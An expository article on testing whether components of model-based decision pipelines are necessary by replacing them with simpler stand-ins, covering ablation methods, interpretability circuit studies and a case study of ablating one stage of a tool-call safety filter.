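# Testing which parts of a model-based decision pipeline are necessary by replacing them

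## Being causal and being necessary in a decision pipeline

A decision pipeline is a chain of components, at least one of them a learned model, that turns an input into a decision or an action. Examples include a bank's fraud filter and a software agent. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes such an agent as a sequence of model calls, retrievals and tool calls that produces a decision. A component is any part that can be replaced without changing the rest. It can be as large as a language model or as small as one attention head, a unit inside such a model that moves information between words.

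A common way to test whether a component of a decision pipeline matters is to disturb it and watch the decision. If the decision changes, the component plays a causal part in it. This does not show that the component is necessary, because a much simpler one might have done the job as well. A replacement test checks this by installing a simpler component, called the stand-in, and running the pipeline again.

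The method has no settled name. It draws on causal inference, statistics, neuroscience, software testing and interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), and researchers in these fields do not all mean the same thing by "necessary".

### A triage example

Suppose a public office uses a pipeline of three components to sort incoming cases into urgent and routine. A retriever fetches similar past records. A language-model scorer takes the case and the records and returns an urgency score from 0 to 100. A threshold rule marks the case urgent if the score is high enough. The office knows the right answer for 1,000 old cases, 620 of them routine, and the pipeline gets 900 of the 1,000 right. An outcome measure is a number computed from what the pipeline does that represents what the office cares about. Here it is the share of right decisions, 90%.

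A tester adds a fixed amount to every score and reruns the cases, then subtracts the same amount and reruns them again. The two changes flip 400 decisions in total, so the scorer clearly has a causal effect on the outcome.

Next, the tester replaces the language model with a keyword count, which adds up words like "eviction" and "deadline" and converts the total into a score. The pipeline then gets 895 cases right. When the tester instead uses a fixed low score, which sends every case to the routine queue, the pipeline gets 620 right.

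| In the scorer's place | Right decisions | Loss in accuracy | Decisions that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (original) | 900 | – | – |
| Keyword count | 895 | 0.5 points | 55 |
| Constant | 620 | 28 points | at least 280 |

So the pipeline needs a scorer whose scores vary with the case. But if the office can accept a loss of one percentage point of accuracy, the scorer does not have to be a language model.

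The last column shows that the keyword count gets 30 decisions wrong that the original got right, and 25 right that the original got wrong. The net loss is only 5 correct decisions, but 55 decisions change. That matters if the office has promised to treat every case as before, but not if it only cares about accuracy. If all 30 newly wrong decisions are urgent cases that now wait in the routine queue, and the 25 corrected ones are routine cases that no longer skip it, the share of urgent cases that the pipeline catches falls by 30 in 380, or about 8 points, while accuracy falls by half a point. Whether the office needs the language model therefore depends on whether it wants to preserve accuracy, individual decisions or the share of urgent cases caught.

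### Causal involvement

A component is causally involved when some change to its output changes the pipeline's outcome. This definition comes from the interventionist account of causation, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, which holds that causes are things one could manipulate to change their effects. An intervention is a change that comes from outside the system and sets the component's value directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as "an appropriately exogenous causal process", which need not be a human act. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes it in Pearl's notation as do(h := h̃), which means replacing the internal state h with a fixed value h̃ and leaving the rest of the computation intact.

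Saying that a component is causally involved in a decision is a fairly weak claim. It requires only one change to the component that affects the decision, and the component might never make that change by itself. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit inside a language model changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. The edited part influenced the answer, but the experiment had not found the mechanism that normally produces it.

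Knowing that a component is involved also doesn't tell us what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance from causal role because different accounts of what a component does can predict the same effect when someone disturbs it. In the triage case, 400 flipped decisions are compatible with either a scorer that weighs the legal merits of each case or one that mostly reacts to alarming words.

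The opposite mistake is to conclude from a null result that a component does nothing. Mahale built a small artificial agent in which a retrieval step contributes half of the outcome directly and the other half through a later tool call, which copies the retrieved value nine times in ten and inverts it otherwise. When the tool call inverts the value, changing the retrieval shifts the outcome by equal and opposite amounts along the two paths. The measured effect on those runs, about one in ten, is exactly zero, although the retrieval is acting on all of them. The effect is also zero when a tester redraws the action of a step that only ever takes one action. Mahale rightly calls this the absence of a measurement, since nothing was changed. Before interpreting a null result, a tester should check that the component's output changed.

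### Necessity

A component is necessary when no stand-in from a stated class keeps the outcome within a stated tolerance. Let V be the outcome measure, with higher values better, P the pipeline, c the component and S the class of stand-ins. Write $P_{c \leftarrow s}$ for the pipeline with the stand-in s in the place of c, which extends the notation that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, use for overwriting a component's answer with a constant. Let d be the tolerance, the largest loss that the tester will still treat as negligible. Then c is necessary when

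$$V(P) - \max_{s \in S} V(P_{c \leftarrow s}) > d$$

that is, when even the best stand-in in the class costs more than the tolerance.

In the triage case, whether the language model is necessary depends on V and S, even when the scorer and data stay the same. If V is accuracy, S contains keyword counts and constants, and d is 0.01, the best stand-in is the keyword count. The loss is 0.900 − 0.895 = 0.005, so the language model is not necessary. If S contains only constants, the loss rises to 0.280 and the language model is necessary. It is also necessary if S is the full class but V is agreement with the original pipeline's decisions. The original agrees with itself on every case and the keyword count agrees with it on 945 of 1,000, so the loss is 0.055.

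Some consequences follow directly from the formula.

- Enlarging S can only improve the best stand-in, so it can turn "necessary" into "not necessary" and never the reverse.
- If S contains the original component, the loss can never be positive and nothing is ever necessary. The class has to leave out the original and close copies of it, which means that someone has to give "simpler" a definite meaning.
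- The loss can be negative. Had the keyword count repaired 40 errors instead of 25, the pipeline would have got 910 cases right with it, and the language model would have been a handicap.
- A necessary component is always causally involved. If no change to its output could affect the outcome, every stand-in would do as well as the original and the loss would be zero.

Much of the literature uses "necessary" differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the usual textbook definition, that a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Removal compares the component with only one alternative, having nothing in its place, and a component can easily do better than nothing but worse than a keyword count. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in hidden numerical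 states rather than written text, measures "step-wise necessity" by setting one of those states to zero and counting the share of answers that flip. This test measures involvement, and the triage scorer would do very well on it.

### Why one success counts for more than many failures

A tester can show that a part is involved in a decision by finding one change to it that affects the outcome. The part is necessary only if every stand-in in the class fails. A single stand-in that keeps the outcome within the tolerance therefore refutes necessity, apart from sampling error, however many others failed before it. Repeated failures support necessity only relative to the stand-ins the tester tried.

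This matters in practice because the interesting classes are large. "All keyword counts" includes every possible word list, and "all small classifiers" is larger still. A tester tries only a handful of replacements, and the best of these is at most as good as the best in the class. Apart from sampling error, the loss the tester measures is therefore an upper bound on the loss in the formula. Trying too few replacements can make a component look more necessary than it is. Someone who tried only constants on the triage pipeline would have reported a loss of 28 points, which is accurate only for constants.

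A refutation also has limits. The keyword count did well on 1,000 old cases from one office, but it could fail on cases written in another language or by people who have learned which words move a case up the queue. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* makes the general point that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) distinguishes whether a replacement improves a task's result from whether the quality of the component's own decisions accounts for that result. The keyword count's 895 shows that the office could drop the language model, but not why the count does so well. Urgency may be obvious from the wording, or the retriever may have already done the hard part by fetching the right records.

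### Sufficiency

A component is sufficient for an outcome when it can produce that outcome, within the tolerance, without a contribution from the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts it as the behaviour occurring when only that component is active. To test the triage scorer, one would have the retriever return the same empty record for every case and see whether accuracy held. (The threshold would have to stay, since without it no decision comes out.)

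A part of a pipeline can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient for it, and the reverse is also possible. The threshold rule may well be necessary, but it can't triage anything without scores. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the reverse case in an idealized model where several internal parts contribute to the same decision. Copying in any one part's value from a matched input flips the decision, but removing any one part does not, because in the constructed case each removal shifts the balance by only half of what a flip requires. Someone who ran only one of these experiments would call each part decisive or dispensable, depending on which one they ran. Philosophers call a closely related situation overdetermination.

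In a replacement test, calling the language model unnecessary means that some stand-in is sufficient in its place, given the rest of the pipeline. Swapping values inside a model shows less. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods for studying brains and neural networks, note that a successful swap can show that altering a component is sufficient to alter the behaviour, but not that the component is necessary, since the same behaviour might arise in other ways. They add that neuroscientists commonly search for groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and that the value of this is disputed.

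Joshi and colleagues make the same complaint about interpretability research. An experimenter intervenes on a set of components, sees the output change, and calls the set "the" mechanism, though other pathways may work equally well. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how strong a claim they took verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to imply, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results. They also reserve "necessity" for the claim that the output on one particular input would have been different without the component. This is closer to Pearl's probability of necessity than to a loss averaged over 1,000 cases.

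### Importance scores and the mere presence of information

An importance score measures how much a component or an input contributes, usually to rank it against others. One such score is the closest formal counterpart to the definition of necessity. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the importance of an input feature as V of the best possible predictor minus V of the best possible predictor that ignores the feature. Researchers still build on this definition, for instance in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026).

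The score of Williamson and colleagues closely resembles a replacement test but differs in three ways. First, it compares two ideal predictors and so describes the data, whereas a replacement test describes one existing pipeline. Williamson and colleagues point out that a feature of great predictive value can look unimportant because a given algorithm makes little use of it. Second, their score can't be negative, since the best predictor overall is at least as good as the best one that ignores some of the features. Third, their score has no built-in tolerance. They say that whether a loss is large enough to matter "depends on context", while the definition of necessity requires a number from the tester.

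A component's score therefore doesn't establish whether the component is necessary. Replacing the triage scorer with a constant lowers accuracy by 28 points, yet a keyword count can still replace it. A check that catches three catastrophic errors a year barely changes average accuracy, but that doesn't make it dispensable. No single score is right in such cases. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls the notion of variable importance "inherently subjective" and notes that a practitioner may want a lower score for a feature whose information is largely available elsewhere.

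The finding that a component contains some piece of information is weaker than any of these. Researchers usually establish it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the topic of a text, from a network's internal activity. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that anything downstream uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. In practice, He and colleagues conclude, decoding alone does not guarantee that the information is necessary for the task, and it has to be combined with causal manipulation. For example, a probe might well recover the writer's age from the triage scorer's internal states even if age had no effect on the scores.

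### The choices a tester has to make

Since the verdict depends on V, S and d, the tester has to choose them, along with a few other things. The order matters, because someone who picks the stand-ins or the tolerance after seeing the results can get either answer. Zhang and Chang's procedure for reading replacement studies also starts with the decision at stake and then moves to what the experimenters changed and what they measured. For someone planning a test, a workable order is this:

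1. Decide what the answer is for. Cutting costs, improving a component and explaining a past decision call for different tests. On 60 runs of Mahale's artificial agent, a rule that looks for the step where the outcome became inevitable and a rule that looks for the step whose own action made the most difference named different steps 52 times. Mahale considers both answers defensible.

2. Draw the boundary of the component. The triage scorer could mean the language model alone or the model together with its prompt and the conversion to a 0–100 scale. Zhang and Chang warn in particular against changing a decision rule and what follows from it at the same time. If a new monitor for an agent also comes with new recovery instructions, a better result may be due to the instructions.

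3. Choose the outcome measure and the cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists, among the assumptions that researchers tend to leave unstated, that the metric reflects the property they care about. Of the 94 records that Zhang and Chang examined, only 33 compared results on tasks that the agent actually carried out, and 49 relied on something narrower, such as a component's own score or a simulation. They picked the records by hand, so the proportions say little about the wider literature.

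4. Fix the class of stand-ins, including at least one that has a real chance of succeeding. For the office this means keyword counts as well as constants.

5. Fix the tolerance, in the units of the outcome measure, before running anything. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool that simulates people's reactions to product and policy changes, is a good example of the discipline involved. Its developers declared in advance that the simulation would count as helpful only if it raised accuracy by at least 6 points on average and if, for most of the models they tried, it fixed more cases than it broke. The gain fell about half a point short and they reported a null result.

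6. Decide how to install the stand-in and what else may change. One can overwrite the component's answer or switch the component off, and one can leave the other parts as they are or retrain them to suit the newcomer. These can give very different results.

7. Run both versions on the same cases and count the decisions lost and gained as well as the net difference. The half-point loss in the triage example is also only an estimate from 1,000 cases, and showing that the true loss is below one point takes an equivalence test, which is not the same as failing to find a difference.

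8. Write the verdict with its conditions attached. For the triage office it would be something like: "On these 1,000 cases, with the retriever and threshold unchanged, a keyword count came within one point of the language model's accuracy, and it decided 55 cases differently."

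## Choosing the simpler stand-in

The result of a replacement test depends on what replaces the component. Common stand-ins range from a blank value to a working model. Each removes part of what the component contributed and keeps the rest, so if the outcome stays the same, the pipeline did not need the removed part.

| Stand-in | What it removes | What it keeps | What a surviving outcome shows |
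|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the component's usual level | An empty slot | The other parts manage with a blank |
| A fixed constant | All variation between cases | A level the tester picks | The outcome does not depend on how the output varies |
| The component's mean output | All variation between cases | Its average level | At most, the average level matters |
| A random draw at the component's own rate | The link between case and output | How often each output occurs | Only the frequencies matter |
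| Its outputs shuffled across inputs | The link between case and output | Real outputs, each one intact | Any realistic output will do |
| Its output on a similar input | Whatever depends on the difference between the two inputs | Whatever the two inputs share | The component need not register that difference |
| A hand-written rule | Everything the rule ignores | A few stated features of the case | Those features are enough |
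| A small model | Whatever only the larger component can compute | Patterns a small model can learn | The job does not need a component of this size |

Zeros, constants, means, random draws and shuffled outputs all carry no information about the case, but they can give different results. Suppose the triage pipeline marks 380 of its 1,000 cases urgent and gets 900 right. With a constant low score it gets 620 right. With a random draw that marks 38% of cases urgent it gets about 529 right, because it is right on 62% of the 620 routine cases and 38% of the 380 urgent ones. So the scorer seems to add 371 correct decisions compared with the random draw and only 280 compared with the constant. But the random draw still sends about 380 cases to the urgent queue, while the constant sends none, so only the random draw would pass if the office cared only about giving the urgent team a steady workload.

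For a single score, drawing at random and shuffling come to nearly the same thing. They differ when the output has several parts. If the scorer also writes a reason, drawing the score and the reason separately can pair a score of 95 with a reason for waiting. Shuffling moves both together. (None of this is the same as switching the component off, since a pipeline may route around a part that gives no answer.)

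### Activation patching and resampling

Activation patching is the usual way to substitute a stand-in value inside a neural network. As Li and Janson (2024) define it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the tester runs the model as usual up to the component, replaces the component's value with another, and computes everything after it from the new value. The change affects every later part that uses the component's value. To limit the change to one later part, the tester can patch only the connection to that part, so the others still receive the original value.

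In interpretability research, ablation means replacing a component's value with one that is meant to be uninformative. Resample ablation uses the value the same component produces on another, randomly drawn input. A more careful version uses a matched input that differs only in what the task depends on. For a sentence whose correct ending is one of two names, the matched input might be the same sentence with other names in it. The replacement then preserves what the two sentences share, such as grammar and length, so the test isolates the effect of the names.

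Someone has to invent matched inputs for each task, and Li and Janson point out that there may be no suitable pairs for general behaviours. Matched inputs also leave some information about the original input in the component's value, and that information might be useful for the task. If the outcome survives the replacement, that may be because of what the pair had in common.

### Why blank values exaggerate importance

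Replacing a component's output with a blank, such as zero or the mean, can make the component look more important than it is, because the later parts process the blank like any other value. Suppose a component reports which department should handle a case, as 1 for housing, 2 for benefits or 3 for immigration. If half the cases concern housing and half immigration, the mean is 2, and the later parts treat every case as a benefits claim. Zero doesn't correspond to any department, so its effect depends on how the later parts happen to handle it. Either blank removes the correct department and also introduces a misleading value, which can cause errors of its own.

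Li and Janson call the second effect spoofing. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' values in a way that never came up in training. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs with opposite labels and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were removed, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the tester instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

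The problem arises easily in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because all its components read from and write to one shared running total, the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can give later, relevant components inputs outside their normal range. Replacing the component's output with its mean does this less, because the mean preserves whatever the component writes on most inputs. When the researchers cut a model down to the components a task needs, they had to keep more components to maintain its performance with zeros than with means.

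### Optimal ablation

If every blank risks some spoofing, a tester can look for the one that does the least harm. Li and Janson do this by replacing the component's output with the constant that minimises the expected loss. In the notation used for necessity, with P the pipeline, c the component and X an input drawn from the task's distribution D, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(P_{c \leftarrow a}(X),\, P(X)\big)$$

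Here the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered model's prediction is from the original model's prediction on the same input, not from the correct answer. The component's importance is the loss that remains when a* is in place.

No stand-in that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the expected loss with the constant a. A random value drawn independently of the input has an expected loss equal to the average of g over the values it might take, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. In the triage example, the random draw is a mixture of "always routine", which gets 620 right, and "always urgent", which gets 380 right, so the number it gets right on average must lie between them. If the class of stand-ins is everything that ignores the input, the loss under a* is therefore the one needed in the definition of necessity. This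 holds only when the outcome measure is an average over cases. The steadiness of the urgent team's workload is not such an average, which is why the random draw could beat the constant on that measure.

No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by stochastic gradient descent. They run the altered model on small batches of inputs and adjust the constant each time in the direction that lowers the loss. If the search stops short of the optimum, the component will still look somewhat more important than it is. A tester should also score the constant on cases that weren't used to fit it.

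One study compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other, whose name the model must supply. The study replaced each of the model's 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn. A feed-forward block transforms the representation of each word separately. For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zeros, 33.0% of that under means and 17.7% of that under resampled values. So most of the loss measured by the older methods came from the replacement value.

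The optimal constant gave the lowest loss by construction, so a better check is whether it ranks the components sensibly. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from matched inputs, which they consider the best of the earlier measures where good pairs exist. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant, 0.828 for resampled values, 0.825 for means and 0.590 for zeros.

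The choice also affected where a model seemed to store facts. In GPT-2-XL, a larger model of the same family, Li and Janson erased the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the original values of a few layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. When they erased the subject with an optimal constant, restoring five late attention layers recovered up to 42.6% of the probability. With random noise, the standard method, the best group of five recovered 20.2%. Groups in the middle of the model recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% with noise.

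Li and Janson acknowledge two weaknesses of optimal ablation. Some components always send a strong, exact signal, so no constant is a neutral replacement for them. A fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the model had not been using for the task. They think this is unlikely in complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. It is still a concern when explaining how the model works, but it matters less when deciding whether the component can be removed, because the outcome was preserved either way.

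### How much the choice matters

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports one of the starkest differences. He trained a model with the GPT-2-small architecture and ranked its individual feed-forward units and attention channels by how much each added to the score of the predicted word. The top-ranked ones formed the circuit, the small set of components that supposedly carries the prediction. He then replaced either the circuit or everything else, trying three different replacement values for each.

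| Replacement value | Circuit removed: predictions that changed | Only the circuit kept: predictions that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

When the circuit is removed, results with the three replacement values differ by at most seven points, but when only the circuit is kept, zeros preserve eleven times as many predictions as resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a given word lowers the predicted word's score. In this model, the contributions against the predicted word were a median of twenty times the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these negative contributions, so the predicted word can score higher than it did in the intact model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which a kept circuit can give the right word more probability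 than the full model does when the neurons outside the circuit suppress that word on balance.

Zeros can therefore mislead in either direction. They made single components look too important in Li and Janson's comparison and Oskin's circuit look too capable. The larger the share of a model that the tester replaces, the more the result depends on the filler. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71–95% of the connections cut accuracy to half a percent or less in models with 410 million parameters or more, although the same models kept 35–90% when the zeros replaced whole components. The researchers also found that circuits did slightly better on inputs from the same band as those used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values, not significant in any with means, and absent with zeros, so they attributed it to the resampled values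 rather than to real specialisation.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference, but it is hard to predict when. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) compared zeros with means as replacement values in circuits for editing strings of symbols. The results agreed closely for operations that combine two strings, but not for operations on a single string. A tester who can do a second run should repeat the test with another uninformative value. If the conclusion changes, the tester should treat it as a result of the replacement value used.

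Oskin's second experiment does this for sufficiency. He searched for the smallest set of components that would reproduce each prediction with everything else at that word zeroed, instead of using a fixed ranking. Then he repeated the search with a richer filler, a fixed linear map that estimates what each layer would normally pass on. The median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the map. He excluded predictions that the filler got right by itself, which were a quarter of the total for the map. The search checks at every step whether the model still produces the known answer, so it shows that small sufficient sets exist but not how to predict them.

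### Random components as a control

Replacing any sizeable part of a network does some damage, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size from outside it. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top tenth of components, ranked by a fast approximation to activation patching. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the examples. They measured accuracy on 200 new examples with the circuit zeroed and again with the random set zeroed, then divided the difference by the model's normal accuracy.

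They wanted to know whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur from one example to the next, and whether it is specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than other tasks. Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks were consistent. At the median, 89% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. They were not specific, though: zeroing a task's own circuit cost only 0.7 points more accuracy than zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks did on average. Circuits made of individual neurons showed the reverse. Only about 4% of an example's circuit recurred, but the task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than the others. (A second way of scoring components gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points.)

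Comparing across tasks is a valuable control because a large drop in accuracy on addition may only mean that the model needs the components being tested for everything. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were feed-forward blocks, and one of the other three was an attention head that attends mostly to the start-of-text marker.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean values in place of zeros, and the conclusions held. The specificity gap was 1.6 points for circuits of whole components and 36.1 for circuits of neurons. For whole components, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. This fits Oskin's result that the choice of replacement values matters much less when removing a circuit than when keeping only the circuit.

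Li and Subramani meant the random control to contain the same mix of attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the circuit, but too few feed-forward blocks lie outside the circuit to allow this. By their counts, the average circuit of whole components under the main scoring method includes more than half of each model's feed-forward blocks, and for addition in Llama-3.2-3B it includes all 28. Some of the circuit's apparent importance may therefore be the general effect of losing feed-forward blocks. The specificity result does not depend on this control, so it is more reliable.

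### Causal scrubbing

Shuffling a component's outputs tests whether they need to depend on the input. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which features of the input matter to the component. The tester replaces the component's output on each case with its output on a randomly chosen case that shares the hypothesized features. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should do little harm.

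For the triage scorer, the hypothesis might be that only whether a deadline falls within a week and whether someone may lose their home matter. The tester gives each case the score of another case with the same two answers. If accuracy stays near 90%, the scorer did not need to be sensitive to anything else on these cases. In a neural network, the tester does the same for each component the hypothesis covers, and freely resamples those that are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

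A vague hypothesis is easier to refute than a detailed one. If the tester lists so many features that each case matches only itself, every swap returns the original score and the test cannot refute the hypothesis. It helps to report how many different cases were available for each swap, and how much worse a plain shuffle did.

### Stand-ins that are too weak or too close to the original

A stand-in can fail for reasons other than its simplicity. Suppose the tester of the triage pipeline forgets to convert the keyword count to the scorer's scale. The counts run from 0 to 12 and the threshold is 50, so every case goes to the routine queue. The pipeline gets 620 cases right, the same as with a constant, and the tester wrongly concludes that keywords are useless. To test a stand-in fairly, the tester should match the format and scale of the original output and put some effort into tuning the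 stand-in on cases set aside for that purpose.

A more elaborate stand-in isn't always stronger. Li and Janson tried to predict GPT-2-XL's output from its intermediate layers. One method replaced all the remaining layers with a trained linear map. Another replaced only their attention outputs with fitted constants and left the feed-forward blocks running. From about layer 35 of 48, the constants reproduced the model's prediction with a loss below 0.01, which the linear map did not reach at any layer. The constants were cruder but replaced less of the model, so the remaining parts could still do most of the computation.

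The opposite mistake is to choose a stand-in that still carries information from the component it replaces. Li and Janson found a small instance of this when they computed mean values separately for each position in a sentence. Only one sentence in the data was long enough to reach the last position, so the mean there identified that sentence. They fixed this by pooling the later positions. They also criticise a method that uses a helper model to decide which parts of an input to hide. The helper takes as input the values it is supposed to hide, so its output can pass on information about them, and it adds computation of its own.

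Distilled stand-ins make this problem worse. Distillation means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. If the office trains a small classifier on the language model's scores and the pipeline does just as well with it, the office has learned that it can run the pipeline without the language model, but not that the language model's judgement was dispensable, because the classifier is a copy of that judgement. The copy may also be unfairly good if the classifier was trained on the same 1,000 cases used for the test, since it could have memorised their scores, as a lookup table could.

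To separate these possibilities, the tester can train the same small classifier twice, once on the language model's scores and once on the correct decisions for old cases, and test both versions on new cases. If both succeed, the office never needed the language model. If only the distilled version, trained on the scores, succeeds, the language model was supplying something in training that the recorded decisions did not. Neither version should see the language model's output on the case it is scoring, because the language model would then still be in the pipeline.

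### Replacing a component with something better

When a simple stand-in does as well as the original component, the component's job may not matter much, or the original may be doing it badly. To find out which, the tester can replace the component with a stronger model or with an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers such as a human expert.

Take the retriever in the triage pipeline. The tester runs the pipeline with an empty record for every case, with the actual retriever, and with records that an expert picked by hand. Here are three results the office might get:

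| Empty record | Actual retriever | Expert's records | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 890 right | 900 right | 903 right | The quality of retrieval hardly matters |
| 890 right | 900 right | 970 right | Retrieval could matter a lot, but this retriever adds little |
| 700 right | 900 right | 905 right | Retrieval matters, and this retriever is nearly as good as the expert |

A downward replacement alone cannot distinguish the first two results. In both, the retriever adds 10 correct decisions, and an office with a tolerance of one percentage point could drop it. But in the second case, the office would then miss the improvement of 70 decisions that a better retriever could bring.

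Replacing a component with an oracle is less informative the closer the component is to the final decision. If an expert supplies the correct urgency score, the threshold rule turns it into the correct decision and the pipeline gets all 1,000 cases right, however good or bad the original scorer was. A result that shows no improvement can also mislead. The language model may be unable to use better records, or someone may have tuned its prompt to the old retriever's output, in which case the improvement would appear only after retuning. If the upward replacement is a stronger model instead of an expert, the tester should first compare the records it fetches with the expert's to check that it does this particular job better.

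## Replacing a component's answer or switching it off

Every stand-in described so far returns an answer in the component's place, even if it is always the same number. A tester can also switch the component off, so the rest of the pipeline has to run without an answer from it. Researchers call both operations ablation, and the difference matters most when the pipeline sends only some of its inputs to the component.

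Suppose the triage office adds a second reader, a slower and more expensive model for borderline cases. A routing rule sends it the 100 cases with urgency scores between 40 and 60, and the second reader returns "urgent" or "routine" for each. As a precaution, the office also has a release rule that moves a case to the routine queue only if the second reader returns "routine" and the file mentions no deadline. All other borderline cases go to the urgent queue.

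If the tester switches the second reader off, the routing rule has nowhere to send the 100 cases and the release rule has no verdict to use. Someone has to decide what happens to those cases, which could all go to the routine queue, all stay in the urgent one, or follow whatever path the software takes when the model times out. The measured difference then reflects that decision as well as the loss of both rules. If the tester instead overwrites every verdict with "urgent", both rules stay in place and the difference comes from the verdicts alone.

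Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations that go by the name of ablation:

| Operation | What the tester does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the component off | The component together with the rules that exist because of it |
| Constant substitution | Calls the component as usual but overwrites its answer with one fixed value | The influence of the component's answers |
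| Repair | Corrects a fault in the component | Whether the outcome follows the component's quality |
| Transplant | Installs a different component that has proved itself elsewhere | Whether the pipeline could make use of a better component |

For a filter that blocks or allows inputs, they give deletion three readings:

- Fail-open: the pipeline allows the inputs that the component would have received.
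- Fail-closed: the pipeline leaves those inputs unresolved and applies its default for unresolved inputs, which is normally to block them.
- Fallback: the pipeline follows the path that its programmers wrote for times when the component is unavailable.

Few researchers say which reading they used. In a sample of 19 filters with several stages, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found 16 whose developers measured the stages by removing or isolating them. Only one report fully stated what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage, and none used a constant. (The sample was not a systematic review.)

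Inside a transformer, deletion is easier to define. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so adding zero is the same as leaving the component out. But deletion and replacement can still give different results. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a component with swapping in its output from another input of similar difficulty. They had GPT-2-small complete factual sentences and measured how much each operation changed its preference for the right answer over a wrong one. For the first feed-forward block, swapping produced a mean squared change 2.3 times as large as zeroing did. The block ranked ninth of 24 components by zeroing alone, but first by the difference between the two measures.

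Those two ranks aren't directly comparable, since one orders the components by an effect and the other by a gap between effects. The swap also inserts a plausible but wrong value, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson warn about. Guo and colleagues are interested in that effect because it suggests that the block passes on something specific to the sentence. Their index of the change fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the swapped-in value came from a sentence about the same relation, such as another sentence about citizenship.

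### Three meanings of "off" for one stage

Routing can make the gap much wider. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied BARBICAN, a filter their research group built to sit between a language model and the external tools it calls. BARBICAN has four documented stages. One matches fixed patterns, one compares an input's meaning with reference examples, and one sets two thresholds on the resulting score. The last, arbitration, is a small neural classifier that receives only the inputs whose scores fall between the thresholds. If no stage resolves an input, BARBICAN blocks it.

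The researchers ran BARBICAN on 25,000 prompts, half labelled malicious and half benign. Their unaltered run reproduced the filter's recorded evaluation exactly. The arbitration stage received 7,453 of the prompts, and 96.82% of these were malicious. The researchers then switched the stage off or fixed its verdict:

| Change to the arbitration stage | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Deletion, fail-open | 674 |
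| Deletion, fail-closed | 135 |
| Deletion, fallback | 12 |
| Verdict always "malicious" | 12 |
| Verdict always "benign" | 140 |

The largest figure is 56 times the smallest, although all three deletions switch off the same classifier. Under the fail-open reading, the 7,453 inputs counted as allowed, and a later step that re-examines allowed inputs blocked 6,767 of them again. The original pipeline had also allowed 12 of the remaining 686, so the deletion changed 674 decisions. Without the later step, it would have changed 7,441. The number of changed decisions therefore depends heavily on a part of the filter unrelated to the classifier.

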